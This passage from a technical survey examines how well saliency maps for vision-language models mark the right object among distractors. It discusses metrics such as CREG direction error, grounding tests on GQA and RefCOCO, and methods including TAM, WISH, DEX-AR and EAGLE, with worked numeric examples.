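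A map that marks only one of the relevant objects can still have a perfect mass accuracy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, score each step of the reasoning separately. They subtract the map's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and average the result inside each relevant object's box. For steps that need only one object or one of several alternatives, they take the best box. For steps that relate or compare objects, they score each set of objects and take the mean. If a question compares a sphere and a cube, leaving out the cube lowers the mean, but a high score for the sphere can make up for it. Box scores of 4 for the sphere and 0 for the cube have the same mean as scores of 2 and 2. Taking the lower of the two scores would be a stricter test of whether the map marks both.

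### Two marked objects and the relation between them

Even a map that marks both objects equally may leave out how the network combined them. Consider two networks that each give an output of 2 when a sphere and a cube are visible:

| Visible objects | Network that adds evidence | Network that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sphere only | 1 | 0 |
| Cube only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

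To score the sphere, we can average its effect when it appears first and when it appears second. That gives $(1+1)/2 = 1$ for the first network and $(0+2)/2 = 1$ for the second. The cube also gets 1 in both, so the two networks have the same map, although only the second one relates the objects to each other. If $v$ is the output for a given set of visible objects, an interaction score separates them:

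$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{sphere}) - v(\text{cube}) + v(\text{neither})$$

It is 0 for the first network and 2 for the second.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and Fumagalli, 2025) computes scores of this kind for models that rate how well an image matches a text. It also extends the pointing game to pairs, and reports that its pairwise explanations beat ordinary maps on COCO and ImageNet photographs. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) goes further and scores logical formulas. In one text example, LRP gives high scores to "not" and "bad" separately, while the new method gives a high score to their combination.

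Pairwise scores take a lot of computation, since an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. They also don't show which relation the network checks. A network that checks whether two objects have the same size and one that checks whether they have the same colour could both give an interaction of 2.

Katakam tested a task in which the label depends on the exclusive-or of values in parts of a small shape, and concluded that the task needs second-order methods because the gradients cancel out on average. That reason applies better to a map averaged over many images than to a map of one image. If $f(a,b) = ab$, with $a$ and $b$ each either 1 or $-1$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages to zero over many images but is never zero in any single image. In Katakam's results, the highest point of integrated gradients fell on the shape in 20% of images, compared with 5% for a random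 map. Ordinary maps can therefore find some of the relevant pixels in such a task, even though they can't show how the values combine.

### Reading a map as a compass

In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) examine whether a map contains the direction from one object to another. They ask a vision-language model whether a target object B is left of, right of, above or below a reference object A. An attribution method gives each patch a score $r$, and CREG converts these scores into directions around A.

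If A's centre is at $(x_A, y_A)$, a patch at $(x, y)$ has the direction and distance

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(-(y - y_A),\; x - x_A\big), \qquad \rho = \sqrt{(x-x_A)^2 + (y-y_A)^2}$$

so that 0° is right and 90° is up. CREG divides the circle into eight sectors and adds up the scores in each, giving less weight to distant patches:

$$P(\theta_k) = \frac{\sum_{\text{patches in sector } k} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{\text{all patches}} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

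Here $\sigma$ is 1.2 times the distance between the two objects. The direction error is the angle between the centre of the highest sector, $\theta_{\text{peak}}$, and the true direction from A to B:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\big((\theta_{\text{peak}} - \theta_{\text{true}} + 180°) \bmod 360°\big) - 180°\Big|$$

It ranges from 0° to 180°, and a random map should average about 90°. Tan and colleagues also score a box-only control, which is an artificial map with equal scores inside B's box and zero elsewhere. These are the mean errors on Qwen2-VL-7B for three sets of photographs:

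| Map | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-only control | 15.0° | 14.2° | 32.7° |
| Transformer Attribution | 49.4° | 49.2° | 61.1° |
| Grad-CAM | 53.5° | 54.8° | 63.1° |
| RISE | 56.9° | 47.1° | 62.0° |
| Attention rollout | 76.1° | 72.0° | 74.8° |
| Integrated gradients | 79.1° | 90.7° | 75.3° |
| Random | 94.2° | 91.4° | 89.9° |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers, and Transformer Attribution does the same after weighting them by gradients. The integrated-gradients figures come from only 60 samples per dataset.

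Each sector is 45° wide, so rounding to its centre gives an average error of about 11°, even for a map that points straight at B. The box-only control comes close to that limit on COCO-Pairs and VG-Spatial, but its error on VSR is about three times as large. The best real methods are 28° to 34° worse than the box, but much better than chance.

Some of this gap may come from the model. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the correct relation in only 55% of the VSR samples and 42% of the VG-Spatial samples, and the scores include the samples it got wrong. If the model used the wrong object, an accurate map would mark that object.

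A low direction error is also weaker evidence of a relation than it seems. Tan and colleagues tested artificial maps on 500 random arrangements of A and B. A single peak on B had an error of 11.5°, and equal peaks on A and B had 12.3°, so the measure hardly distinguishes a map of the target from a map of both objects. The same map with equal peaks would also do well if we swapped the roles of A and B in the question.

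The real maps did not clearly depend on the relation. When Tan and colleagues explained "left" instead of "right" for the same picture and question, the maps hardly changed, and their agreement with the relation being explained was 24.9%, compared with 25% by chance. This is not necessarily an error, because the same two objects may be the evidence for "left" and against "right", just as one sphere can be the evidence for "metal" and against "rubber".

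Swapping the roles of the objects in the question moved the peak by 98.5° on average, with a standard deviation of 52.7°. The paper presents this as a sign that the maps are partly sensitive to the question. But two peaks chosen at random from eight sectors would differ by 90° on average, with a standard deviation of 55°, so the shift is weak evidence of a systematic response.

### Must a correct explanation point at the target?

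CREG's direction error treats evidence in the target's direction as the ideal. Better answers don't come with lower errors, although we might expect them to if the model needed such evidence. On VSR, Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B (72% against 55%), but its best method had a larger error (69.5° against 61.1°). When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 201 examples with an extra objective that rewarded relevance on the target, its accuracy on VSR rose to 75% and the error rose to 70.0°. They conclude only that current attribution methods reveal little about direction, and leave open whether the models represent it internally.

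Experiments that change a model's internal values suggest that some of the evidence lies outside the objects. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language part receives the image as vectors called visual tokens. When they replaced the tokens covering the target with an average vector, the model's success at drawing a box around the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the spatial relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left accuracy on the relation at 95.4%. Replacing both the target's tokens and a margin one token wide around them lowered it to 89.7%.

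The model may still need the target in the picture to answer. The vision encoder had already mixed information between patches before the replacement, and a block of identical vectors might reveal where the object was. But an accurate map of these tokens could put much less weight on the target than the box-only control does.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B, the main model in the CREG study. They showed it three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares reliably changed the answer only when the strips of background above and below them were swapped too. The background tokens therefore carry information about the order of the objects, and the model uses it.

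A map that correctly marked such strips could score badly under CREG. Suppose the target is to the left of the reference, and the map gives 100 units to each object's strip after weighting by distance. The reference's strip puts 50 units in the "up" sector and 50 in "down". The target's strip might put 40 in "left" and 30 in each of the two diagonal sectors beside it. The sector with the most units is then "up" or "down", so the error is 90°, the same as chance.

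The right mask may therefore depend on where in the model we compute the map. A map over tokens describes what the language part of the model received, including the strips. A map over pixels also traces the signal back through the vision encoder, and the information in the strips may have come from the object's pixels. The object's outline could then be a reasonable mask for the pixel map but a poor one for the token map.

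## Can questions about photographs be matched to objects in the same way?

The target of a CLEVR question is known because a computer built the scene and kept a complete list of its contents. A photograph has no such list, so somebody has to decide which pixels a question is about. Researchers have done this by recording where people look, taking the objects from hand-made scene graphs, and asking people to outline the answer. They have also started from an outlined object and asked people to describe it.

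### What people sharpen to find an answer

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people blurred photographs with questions and let them sharpen parts of each photograph by rubbing them with the mouse. The sharpened parts make up a map of what the person needed to see. Their dataset, VQA-HAT, has maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

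In a first version, people saw the question but not the answer, and some stopped sharpening too early. A person asked how many players are visible might find two of the three, answer "two" and leave the third blurred. In a second version, people also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. Das and colleagues then showed the partly sharpened photographs to new people, who answered 75.2% of the questions correctly with maps from the first version and 78.7% with maps from the second. With the original photographs the figure was 80.0%, so the second version left out little that people needed.

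The regions people unblur to answer a question can still include more than the object it asks about. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that people add noise when they unblur irrelevant regions. In a crowded photograph, those regions may well be distractors, since someone looking for one player may have to unblur another to rule him out. People may also unblur too little. A jersey's colour often remains visible through the blur, so a person asked about it may hardly unblur the jersey.

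Agreement with these maps is also weak evidence of selectivity. Different people's maps for the same question, compared on a 14 by 14 grid, had a mean rank correlation of 0.623. A map that favours the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, and a program that predicts where people look without seeing the question reached 0.497. The attention maps of two VQA models, which depend on the question, reached only about 0.25. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, the program's correlation fell to −0.06, below the best attention map's 0.11.

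### Pointers from a scene graph

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, came closest to copying CLEVR. They generated 22 million questions from scene graphs of 113,000 photographs, in which annotators had listed objects, attributes and relations and drawn a box around each object. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the table, checks that it is white, follows the relation "on" to the apple and reads off its colour. Pointers link words in the question and answer to the boxes. As with CLEVR's spatial questions, it is unclear whether the mask should include the table.

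With photographs, the list of objects can be incomplete. CLEVR's `unique` step checks the whole scene, but a GQA program can check only the objects annotators listed. If they listed one of two apples, "the apple" looks unambiguous when it isn't. Hudson and Manning therefore ran object detectors with a low threshold, so that even a doubtful second apple would count. They used "the apple" only when the detectors found no second apple, and otherwise used a longer phrase, such as "the apple on the left".

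They also measured how much of a model's attention falls on the region that the question or answer refers to. Two models that received the photograph as a list of detected objects scored 78% and 82%. The score dropped to 43% with an ordinary grid of image features. Hudson and Manning conclude that object features let a model focus more precisely. But a list of objects already leaves out much of the background, so part of the difference may not come from choosing the right object.

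### Outlines of the answer

*Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2022) uses photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Two trained workers each outlined the region that shows the answer. About 60% of the pairs of outlines had an intersection over union of at least 0.8, but slightly more than 10% had one of 0.2 or less. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, has 9,998 questions and keeps the larger outline from each pair, because the smaller one often lay inside it.

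These questions are valuable because they come from a real need, but they are a weak test of selectivity. Chen and colleagues wanted exactly one region per question, so they removed 183 of 11,019 questions whose answers referred to several regions. For some of these, different regions would have led to the same answer.

The outlined regions are also large. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues marked the whole photograph, which gave an average intersection over union of 33%. The best of six models scored 27.4%. The baseline score equals the average share of the photograph that the true region covers, so these regions fill about a third of the picture on average, compared with less than 3% for the target in CLEVR-XAI. Photographers who want to know what they are holding tend to move the camera close to it, so the image often has one main object.

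### Descriptions that single out one object

To collect referring expressions, researchers reverse the procedure and choose the object first. In *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) picked objects in COCO photographs that contained two to four objects of the same category, each filling at least 5% of the picture. One worker wrote a description meant to fit only the chosen object. Another read it and clicked on the object it seemed to describe, and the researchers kept the description only if the click landed inside the chosen object's outline. The resulting dataset, RefCOCOg, covers 54,822 objects in 26,711 photographs.

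RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a game in which one player describes an outlined object and the other has to click on it. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) compares these datasets with a third, RefCOCOg, on a photograph of three giraffes. In RefCOCO, the target is the "giraffe on left". In RefCOCO+, where players may not use location words, it is the "giraffe with lowered head". RefCOCOg has longer phrases, such as "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn".

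The same paper reports an average of 3.9 objects of the same type per photograph in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, and 1.63 in RefCOCOg. Mao and colleagues required at least two such objects in each RefCOCOg photograph, so the 1.63 probably leaves out the target. *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics* (2019) gives an average of eight candidate regions per photograph for RefCOCOg. A typical photograph in that dataset would then have about eight objects, with two or three in the target's category.

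Having the second worker click on the described object doesn't catch every ambiguous description. If a phrase fits two players in the photograph equally well, the worker will still click on the intended one about half the time. The outline also covers only the described object, even when the phrase mentions another, as in "giraffe hugging another giraffe".

A referring expression also has no answer for a saliency map to explain. Mao and colleagues point out that it can become a question such as "where in the image is the car in red?", with a box as the answer. But the model's output then already gives the location, so a map that agrees with it adds less than a map for a one-word answer like "metal" does. To get a one-word answer, someone has to write a new question about the described object.

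### Why two giraffes are harder than a giraffe and a zebra

Suppose a map adds up the evidence for each part of the phrase "giraffe with lowered head". Each of three giraffes gets 6 units for "giraffe", and the target gets 2 more for "lowered head". The target's mass accuracy is then $8/20 = 0.40$, barely above the 0.33 it would get if the map treated all three alike. If zebras replace the other two giraffes and get no units, mass accuracy rises to 1. The evidence for "lowered head" is equally weak in both photographs, but mass accuracy reveals this only when the other animals are also giraffes.

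An ordinary classifier can't be expected to pass the harder test, because it has one output for all giraffes. The attribution method can also cause a failure. Grad-CAM, which marked both copies of a repeated class in the grids, would probably colour every giraffe even if the model used only one.

People adapt their descriptions to the same difficulty. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* cites earlier work showing that other objects of the target's type most influence which attributes people mention. For example, if the target is the only animal that isn't a zebra, people don't need to mention its lowered head to identify it.

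A model that combines "giraffe" with "left" can find the target without examining what the animals look like. RefCOCO+ is therefore better for testing whether a map follows appearance, because its descriptions exclude location words, although it has no more giraffes per photograph than RefCOCO.

### One question, several masks

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey, for which GQA may point to only one of several players. Imagine a photograph with two teammates in orange, the left one with the ball, and the question "What colour is the player's jersey?" The table shows what each scheme could mark, and the mass accuracy of two maps:

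| Scheme | Mask | Map on the left jersey | Map on both jerseys equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-graph pointer to the left player | Box around the left player | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Unblurring by someone who stops at the right player | Right jersey | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Unblurring by someone who checks both | Both jerseys | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One outlined region | None, because the question is removed | – | – |
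| Expression "player with the ball" | Outline of the left player | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The map that highlights the left jersey can get a perfect score or zero, depending on which player a volunteer happened to sharpen. For this question, the mask of both jerseys is the most defensible, since either one supports the answer "orange". The pointer makes the annotators' arbitrary choice the correct answer. The referring expression avoids this by changing the question to one with a single target.

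### Deleting objects to test the model

None of these masks establishes which object a model used. Reich and colleagues test this directly, for models that receive a photograph as a list of detected objects. They ask each GQA question three times: with all objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. If $\hat a$ is the model's answer, they call the question well grounded when

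$$\hat a_{\text{relevant}} = \hat a_{\text{all}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_{\text{irrelevant}} \neq \hat a_{\text{all}}$$

The answer need not be correct. A detected object is relevant if its box and an annotated box have an intersection over union above 0.5, and irrelevant if it covers no more than 25% of any annotated object. The main detector finds an average of 91 objects in a photograph, of which 5 are relevant, 62 are irrelevant and the rest are in neither group. A second player who overlaps the first may be in neither group and so be left out of the test.

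These are the results for six of the ten model set-ups, in per cent of about 110,000 questions:

| Model | Correct, all objects | Correct, only relevant | Correct, only irrelevant | Well grounded | Well grounded and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 22.6 | 15.4 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 15.8 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 32.6 | 20.4 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
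| OSCAR+ (other detector) | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 | 20.4 |
| UpDn (other detector) | 64.8 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 33.2 | 23.9 |

UpDn attends to the objects once, and MAC does so in several steps. VisFIS is a training method that rewards a model for relying on relevant objects, VLR applies rules to a scene graph, and OSCAR+ is a large pretrained transformer. OSCAR+ is the most accurate, but fewer than a third of its correct answers are well grounded. Changing the detector raises UpDn's share of well-grounded questions by almost eight points, so comparisons are most reliable between models that use the same detector.

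In Hudson and Manning's test, MAC put 82% of its attention on the relevant region. Here, with different training and another detector, only 23% of its questions are well grounded. An attention map can apparently mark the right object for many questions that the model would have answered the same way without that object.

The low scores come mostly from the second condition. On a smaller version of GQA, about 78% of UpDn's questions met the first condition, but only 17.5% met both. Some of these failures may occur even though the model used the right object, because it still has to answer without that object, and a guess from the question alone can match its earlier answer. In Hudson and Manning's tests, a model that saw only the question was right about 41% of the time. If a perfect model always used the right object and guessed equally well without it, its answer would stay the same for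 about 41% of the questions, so at most about 59% would count as well grounded. The models in the table score far below that.

The jersey question shows how a distractor of the same category can cause a failure. If we delete the left player, the right one still wears orange, so the answer doesn't change and the question counts as badly grounded. Asking about "the player on the left" wouldn't reliably fix this, because the model may answer about the other player when only he remains. If the right player wore white, the same model would change its answer to "white" and pass. The test works best when the correct answer would be different for the distractor.

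Reich and colleagues also compared their categories with three ways of ranking objects in UpDn. They measured the share of relevant objects that came near the top of each ranking, meaning among the first five if five were relevant. For well-grounded questions, the share was 60.9% when objects were ranked by attention, 29.8% by the effect of deleting each object, and 10.4% by Grad-CAM. A random ranking would get about 5%, judging by the average object counts. For badly grounded questions, the figures were 26.6%, 16.0% and 8.5%. Grad-CAM therefore hardly distinguishes the two groups, even though the model's answers depend on the relevant objects in the well-grounded group.

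### Changing the object and keeping the question

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) applied the test to four collections designed to make guessing harder, by giving the test questions different common answers from the training questions. Between 28% and 40% of all questions got answers that were correct but badly grounded, when there should be almost none if these collections required the model to use the right object. On the collection built from VQA-HAT, 33.9% of UpDn's answers were correct but badly grounded, and 11.8% were correct and well grounded. Reich and Schultz attribute the badly grounded correct answers to shortcuts, but some may instead be due to incomplete annotation, as with the orange jerseys.

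Reich and Schultz (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the detected objects often lack information that the annotations assume, so a model can also fail because it never received the relevant object in usable form.

In their new test, GQA-AUG, they keep the question and change the object. If the answer to a question is "cat", they replace the cat in the model's input with a dog, then a bird, and so on, for up to ten new answers. A model that guesses from the question alone can be right for at most one of them. If a second cat remains in the scene, a model that uses the wrong animal will also give the wrong answer.

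UpDn got 16.3% of the altered questions right, and VLR got 81.2%. UpDn answered 3.7% of all questions correctly but with bad grounding, and VLR 4.0%, though for UpDn that was more than a fifth of its correct answers. When Reich and Schultz trained UpDn on inputs that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects, it reached 64.4%. So the model could learn to use the object, and the noisy inputs had probably made it less likely to do so.

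GQA-AUG can make these swaps easily because its models don't receive the photograph. They receive each object's location and a set of word vectors for its name and attributes, so there are no pixels for a saliency map to colour. Current vision-language models take the photograph itself, and removing a player from it means editing the picture and filling the gap. Tests of these models' saliency maps still use the older collections. *AnswerMap* (2026) draws on RefCOCOg, RefCOCO+ and GQA, and *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RefCOCO.

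## Do explanations of current vision-language models find the right object?

A current vision-language model (VLM) writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it computes new probabilities from the image $x$, the prompt $q$ and everything it has written so far:

$$p(y_t \mid x,\, q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The explanation target is therefore the logit of a single token. If the model writes "A woman leads a horse", the map for "horse" should mark the horse and the map for "woman" should mark the woman. For each token, the other objects named in the caption serve as distractors, much like the objects targeted by other questions about the same CLEVR scene.

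In most of these models, the image comes before the text, and each position can take in information only from earlier positions. The visual tokens, which hold the image, therefore can't depend on the question. They also stay the same while the model writes, as Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, point out. This resembles the Relation Network, whose convolutional features were the same for every question. The model has to select the object at later positions, which gather information from both the visual tokens and the text. (PaliGemma is an exception, because its image and prompt tokens exchange information in both directions.)

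### Maps that overlap with those of earlier words

The map for a word often covers objects that the caption has already mentioned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show a photograph in which the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, which the model named earlier. When they compared random pairs of maps, more closely related words had more similar maps. Their starting point is a simple map that multiplies the final vector $F_j$ of each visual token by the output weights $w_t$ of the word:

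$$A_t(j) = \max(0,\; F_j \cdot w_t)$$

Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to interference from earlier words. But if the image comes first, writing "plate" can't change $F_j$. The patch showing the plate must then carry some evidence for "fork", and this map would show the same overlap if the caption had never mentioned a plate. The earlier words are still useful for choosing which maps to subtract.

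The Token Activation Map (TAM) subtracts $E$, an average of the maps of all earlier tokens, including those in the prompt. Words more closely related to the current one get more weight. A factor $s$ scales $E$ to fit $A$ as closely as possible:

$$\bar A = \max\big(0,\; D(A - sE)\big), \qquad s = \frac{A \cdot E}{E \cdot E}$$

$D$ is a filter that removes isolated bright patches. It sorts the nine values in each 3-by-3 window and averages them, giving most weight to the middle ranks.

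Suppose the first map for "fork" gives 6 units to the fork and 4 to the plate, and the map for "plate" gives the fork 1 and the plate 8. Then $s = (6 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 8)/(1^2 + 8^2) = 0.58$. After the subtraction, the fork keeps 5.4 units and the plate falls below zero, so the fork's share rises from 60% to 100%.

The measured gain is smaller. On COCO captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B, the average intersection over union with the named object rose from 21.2% to 27.4%. The subtraction alone raised it to 22.4% and the filter alone to 24.8%. This measure also rises when the explanation covers more of the object, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out distractors.

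The formula has difficulty distinguishing two objects of the same kind. In "a giraffe beside another giraffe", both mentions of "giraffe" have the same output weights and the same visual tokens, so their initial maps are identical. TAM doesn't subtract an earlier token's map when that token is the same as the current one, since that would erase the object. Only the other words in the caption can make the two maps differ.

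A question such as "What material is the sphere?" causes a different problem. The first map for the answer, "metal", is the same as it would be for a question about the cylinder. If TAM treats "sphere" and "metal" as related, it subtracts part of the map for "sphere" from the map for "metal", which could remove the target object. Li and colleagues show plausible maps for colours and actions, but their scored tests on photographs cover words that name objects and words with no visible counterpart, not attributes like "metal".

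### Patches that attract attention without mattering

Another weakness of attention maps is that the weights in each attention head must add up to 1, even when no token is useful. The tokens that receive the weight in that case are called attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes visual tokens that get a lot of attention but have nothing to do with the word. They have very large values in the same few dimensions as the beginning-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models. These sinks result from the tokens' own properties, not from the text, so they can dominate the map whatever the word or question is.

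A large attention weight doesn't imply a large contribution. The head passes on $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the information it offers. If $g$ is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to this sum, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}}{\partial a_j} = g \cdot v_j$$

The score no longer includes the weight $a_j$, so a sink doesn't score higher merely for attracting attention. But a patch that the head barely attended to can now score highly, because the gradient shows what would happen if the patch received more attention. The plain gradient has the same limitation at the pixel level.

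DEX-AR builds its maps from these gradients in four steps:

1. At each layer, it applies the model's output weights to the vector at the last position, to get an early version of the word's logit.
2. It differentiates this logit with respect to every head's attention to the visual tokens.
3. It weights each head by the largest gradient on a visual token minus the largest on a text token, and ignores the head if the result is negative.
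4. It adds up the weighted gradients over all heads and layers.

Bousselham and colleagues use the largest gradient in step 3 because an average would favour large areas such as the sky over a small tennis ball. They use a similar comparison to weight each word's contribution to a map for the whole sentence, so "dress" counts for more than "is".

The localisation test for DEX-AR used models prompted to classify photographs from PASCAL VOC. It scored the maps against the masks of all annotated objects together, as CLEVR-XAI does with its All Objects mask, so it doesn't show whether DEX-AR picks out one object among several. With LLaVA-1.5, 27.8% of DEX-AR's map fell on objects, against 26.6% for the next best method. With PaliGemma it was 20.4%, well below Grad-CAM's 27.0%.

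Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, also use attention gradients but first choose which heads to include. They estimate how far the word's logit would fall if a head could no longer attend to the patches that support the word. Let $G_j$ be the gradient for token $j$ and $\bar G = \sum_k a_k G_k$ its average over all tokens, weighted by attention. If $R$ is the set of visual tokens with $G_j > \bar G$, the head's score is

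$$s = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j (G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

Here is a head that gives most of its attention to a sink:

| Token | Attention $a$ | Gradient $G$ | $a(G - \bar G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the sphere | 0.2 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Sink patch | 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Question text | 0.3 | 1 | −0.24 |

The average gradient is 1.8, and only the sphere's gradient is higher, so the score is $0.64/0.8 = 0.8$. Blocking the sphere would redistribute its attention over the other two tokens and lower the average from 1.8 to 1.0, a drop equal to the score.

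WISH ranks the heads and keeps those before the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then filters each head's gradient map to remove isolated values and combines the maps using a weighted median.

The chosen heads affect the word. Across six models, Wahba and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the image and measured the log-probability of object words in COCO captions. It fell by 0.53 to 1.75, compared with at most 0.04 when they blocked the same number of random heads. Blocking the heads whose maps best fitted the object's true mask had, on average, at most 37% of the effect of blocking the chosen heads. A head can therefore produce a well-placed map while contributing little to the word.

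The maps are still far from precise. On average, most of their score falls outside the named object. On VOC, an average of 38.5% of WISH's map fell inside the object, compared with 27.6% when it used every head with a positive score and 25.3% with random heads. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the Qwen models discussed here, the share was 33.5% for TAM, 32.7% for WISH and 30.2% for raw attention.

### Does the word "a" mark the horse?

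Li and colleagues assume that the maps for words that don't name objects, such as "a", "is" and "on", should be blank. They score these maps by the share of the image that stays below a threshold. Attention rollout gets 96.5% on this measure because it highlights almost nothing, but its average overlap on object words is only 5.7%.

Wahba and colleagues dispute the assumption. When a model writes the "a" in "a horse", it may already be relying on the horse. To test for this, they measure how well the map $M_t$ for such a function word overlaps the object it introduces, then subtract its average overlap with the other objects introduced in the caption. This is the function-word segmentation score:

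$$\text{FWS}_t = S(M_t, B_{\text{own}}) - \frac{1}{|O_t|} \sum_{B \in O_t} S(M_t, B), \qquad S(M,B) = \frac{\sum M B}{\sum M + \sum B - \sum M B}$$

$B_{\text{own}}$ is the mask of the introduced object, and $O_t$ contains the masks of the other objects. The overlap $S$ is a version of intersection over union that needs no threshold.

Suppose the horse covers 100 patches and the woman 50. The map for "a" puts 30 units on the horse, 10 on the woman and 20 on the background. Its overlap is $30/130 = 0.23$ with the horse and $10/100 = 0.10$ with the woman, so the score is the difference, 13%. If the word before "woman" had the same map, it would score −13%, and the two would average to zero. A method therefore can't raise its average score by marking every object or by always marking the biggest one.

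On 2,984 nouns from VOC captions with at least two objects, averaged over six models, the scores were:

| Map | Function-word segmentation score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WISH | 2.68 | 2.10 to 3.24 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.22 | 1.02 to 1.41 |
| TAM | 1.05 | 0.43 to 1.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.67 to 1.10 |
| DEX-AR | 0.77 | 0.25 to 1.26 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.95 |

A perfect map would score 100%, so even WISH shows only a slight preference for the right object. The preference is consistent, though, and a second test supports it. Wahba and colleagues found that removing the patches highlighted for a function word lowered the probability of its noun more than removing those highlighted for other function words. This was true for every method, and the difference was largest for WISH. Li and colleagues' test may therefore penalise accurate maps.

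Each function word in this test has to introduce a class that the caption hasn't named yet, so the distractors are mostly objects of other classes, such as a woman beside a horse. A map that highlights both horses in an image with two could still score well.

### Searching for the regions that matter

EAGLE uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, divide the image into about 64 regions and search for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the word. If $p(S)$ is the word's probability when only $S$ is visible and $V$ is the whole image, EAGLE looks for high values of

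$$F(S) = p(S) + \big(1 - p(V \setminus S)\big)$$

The method starts with the best single region, then repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ most until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 runs of the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, explaining one word took about seven minutes, compared with five seconds for TAM.

EAGLE did best in a pointing game with words from COCO captions. The table gives the percentage of maps whose highest point fell inside the object's outline:

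| Map | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 11.7 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| TAM | 14.3 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| iGOS++ | 55.8 | 59.6 | 51.8 |
| EAGLE | 77.9 | 73.8 | 77.6 |

LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, and iGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask. EAGLE gives every pixel in a region the same score, so its results may depend on how the test breaks ties, as the results for LIME and KernelSHAP did.

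The poor result for TAM on LLaVA-1.5 conflicts with the tests by Wahba and colleagues, where TAM put 39.4% of its score inside the named object on COCO with the same model, more than any other method. The two studies use different measures, but a method that usually points at the wrong place should be unlikely to rank first on the measure Wahba and colleagues used. A difference in the implementation of TAM seems a likely explanation.

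Sufficiency helps EAGLE when an image contains two objects of the same kind. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.9 if either of two cats is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Occlusion would miss both cats, as described earlier. EAGLE ranks both above the background, but the published algorithm then turns this ranking into a map in an odd way. The first region gets a score of 0, and each later region gets the previous score minus the change in $F$ that it causes:

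| Region added | $F$ after adding it | Score in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Left cat | 1.0 | 0 |
| Right cat | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Background | 1.8 | −0.8 |

The cat on the right gets the same score as the background, although the model relies on both cats equally. Which cat comes first is arbitrary, because $F$ is the same for either one. The map would look perfectly selective and count as a hit in the pointing game, even though the selection doesn't come from the model.

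Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to find what caused wrong answers about whether an object was present. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a photograph that contained a surfboard, and EAGLE traced the error to the surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but recognised it when the researchers removed the head of the fork from the image. In these cases the distractor (the surfboard or the fork) affected the answer, so a map that marks it is correct.

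### Evidence that arrives through other words

EAGLE leaves the earlier words in place while it hides parts of the image. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, those words may already describe the object. Hiding the object then has little effect on the final answer, even though the answer depends on the object through those words.

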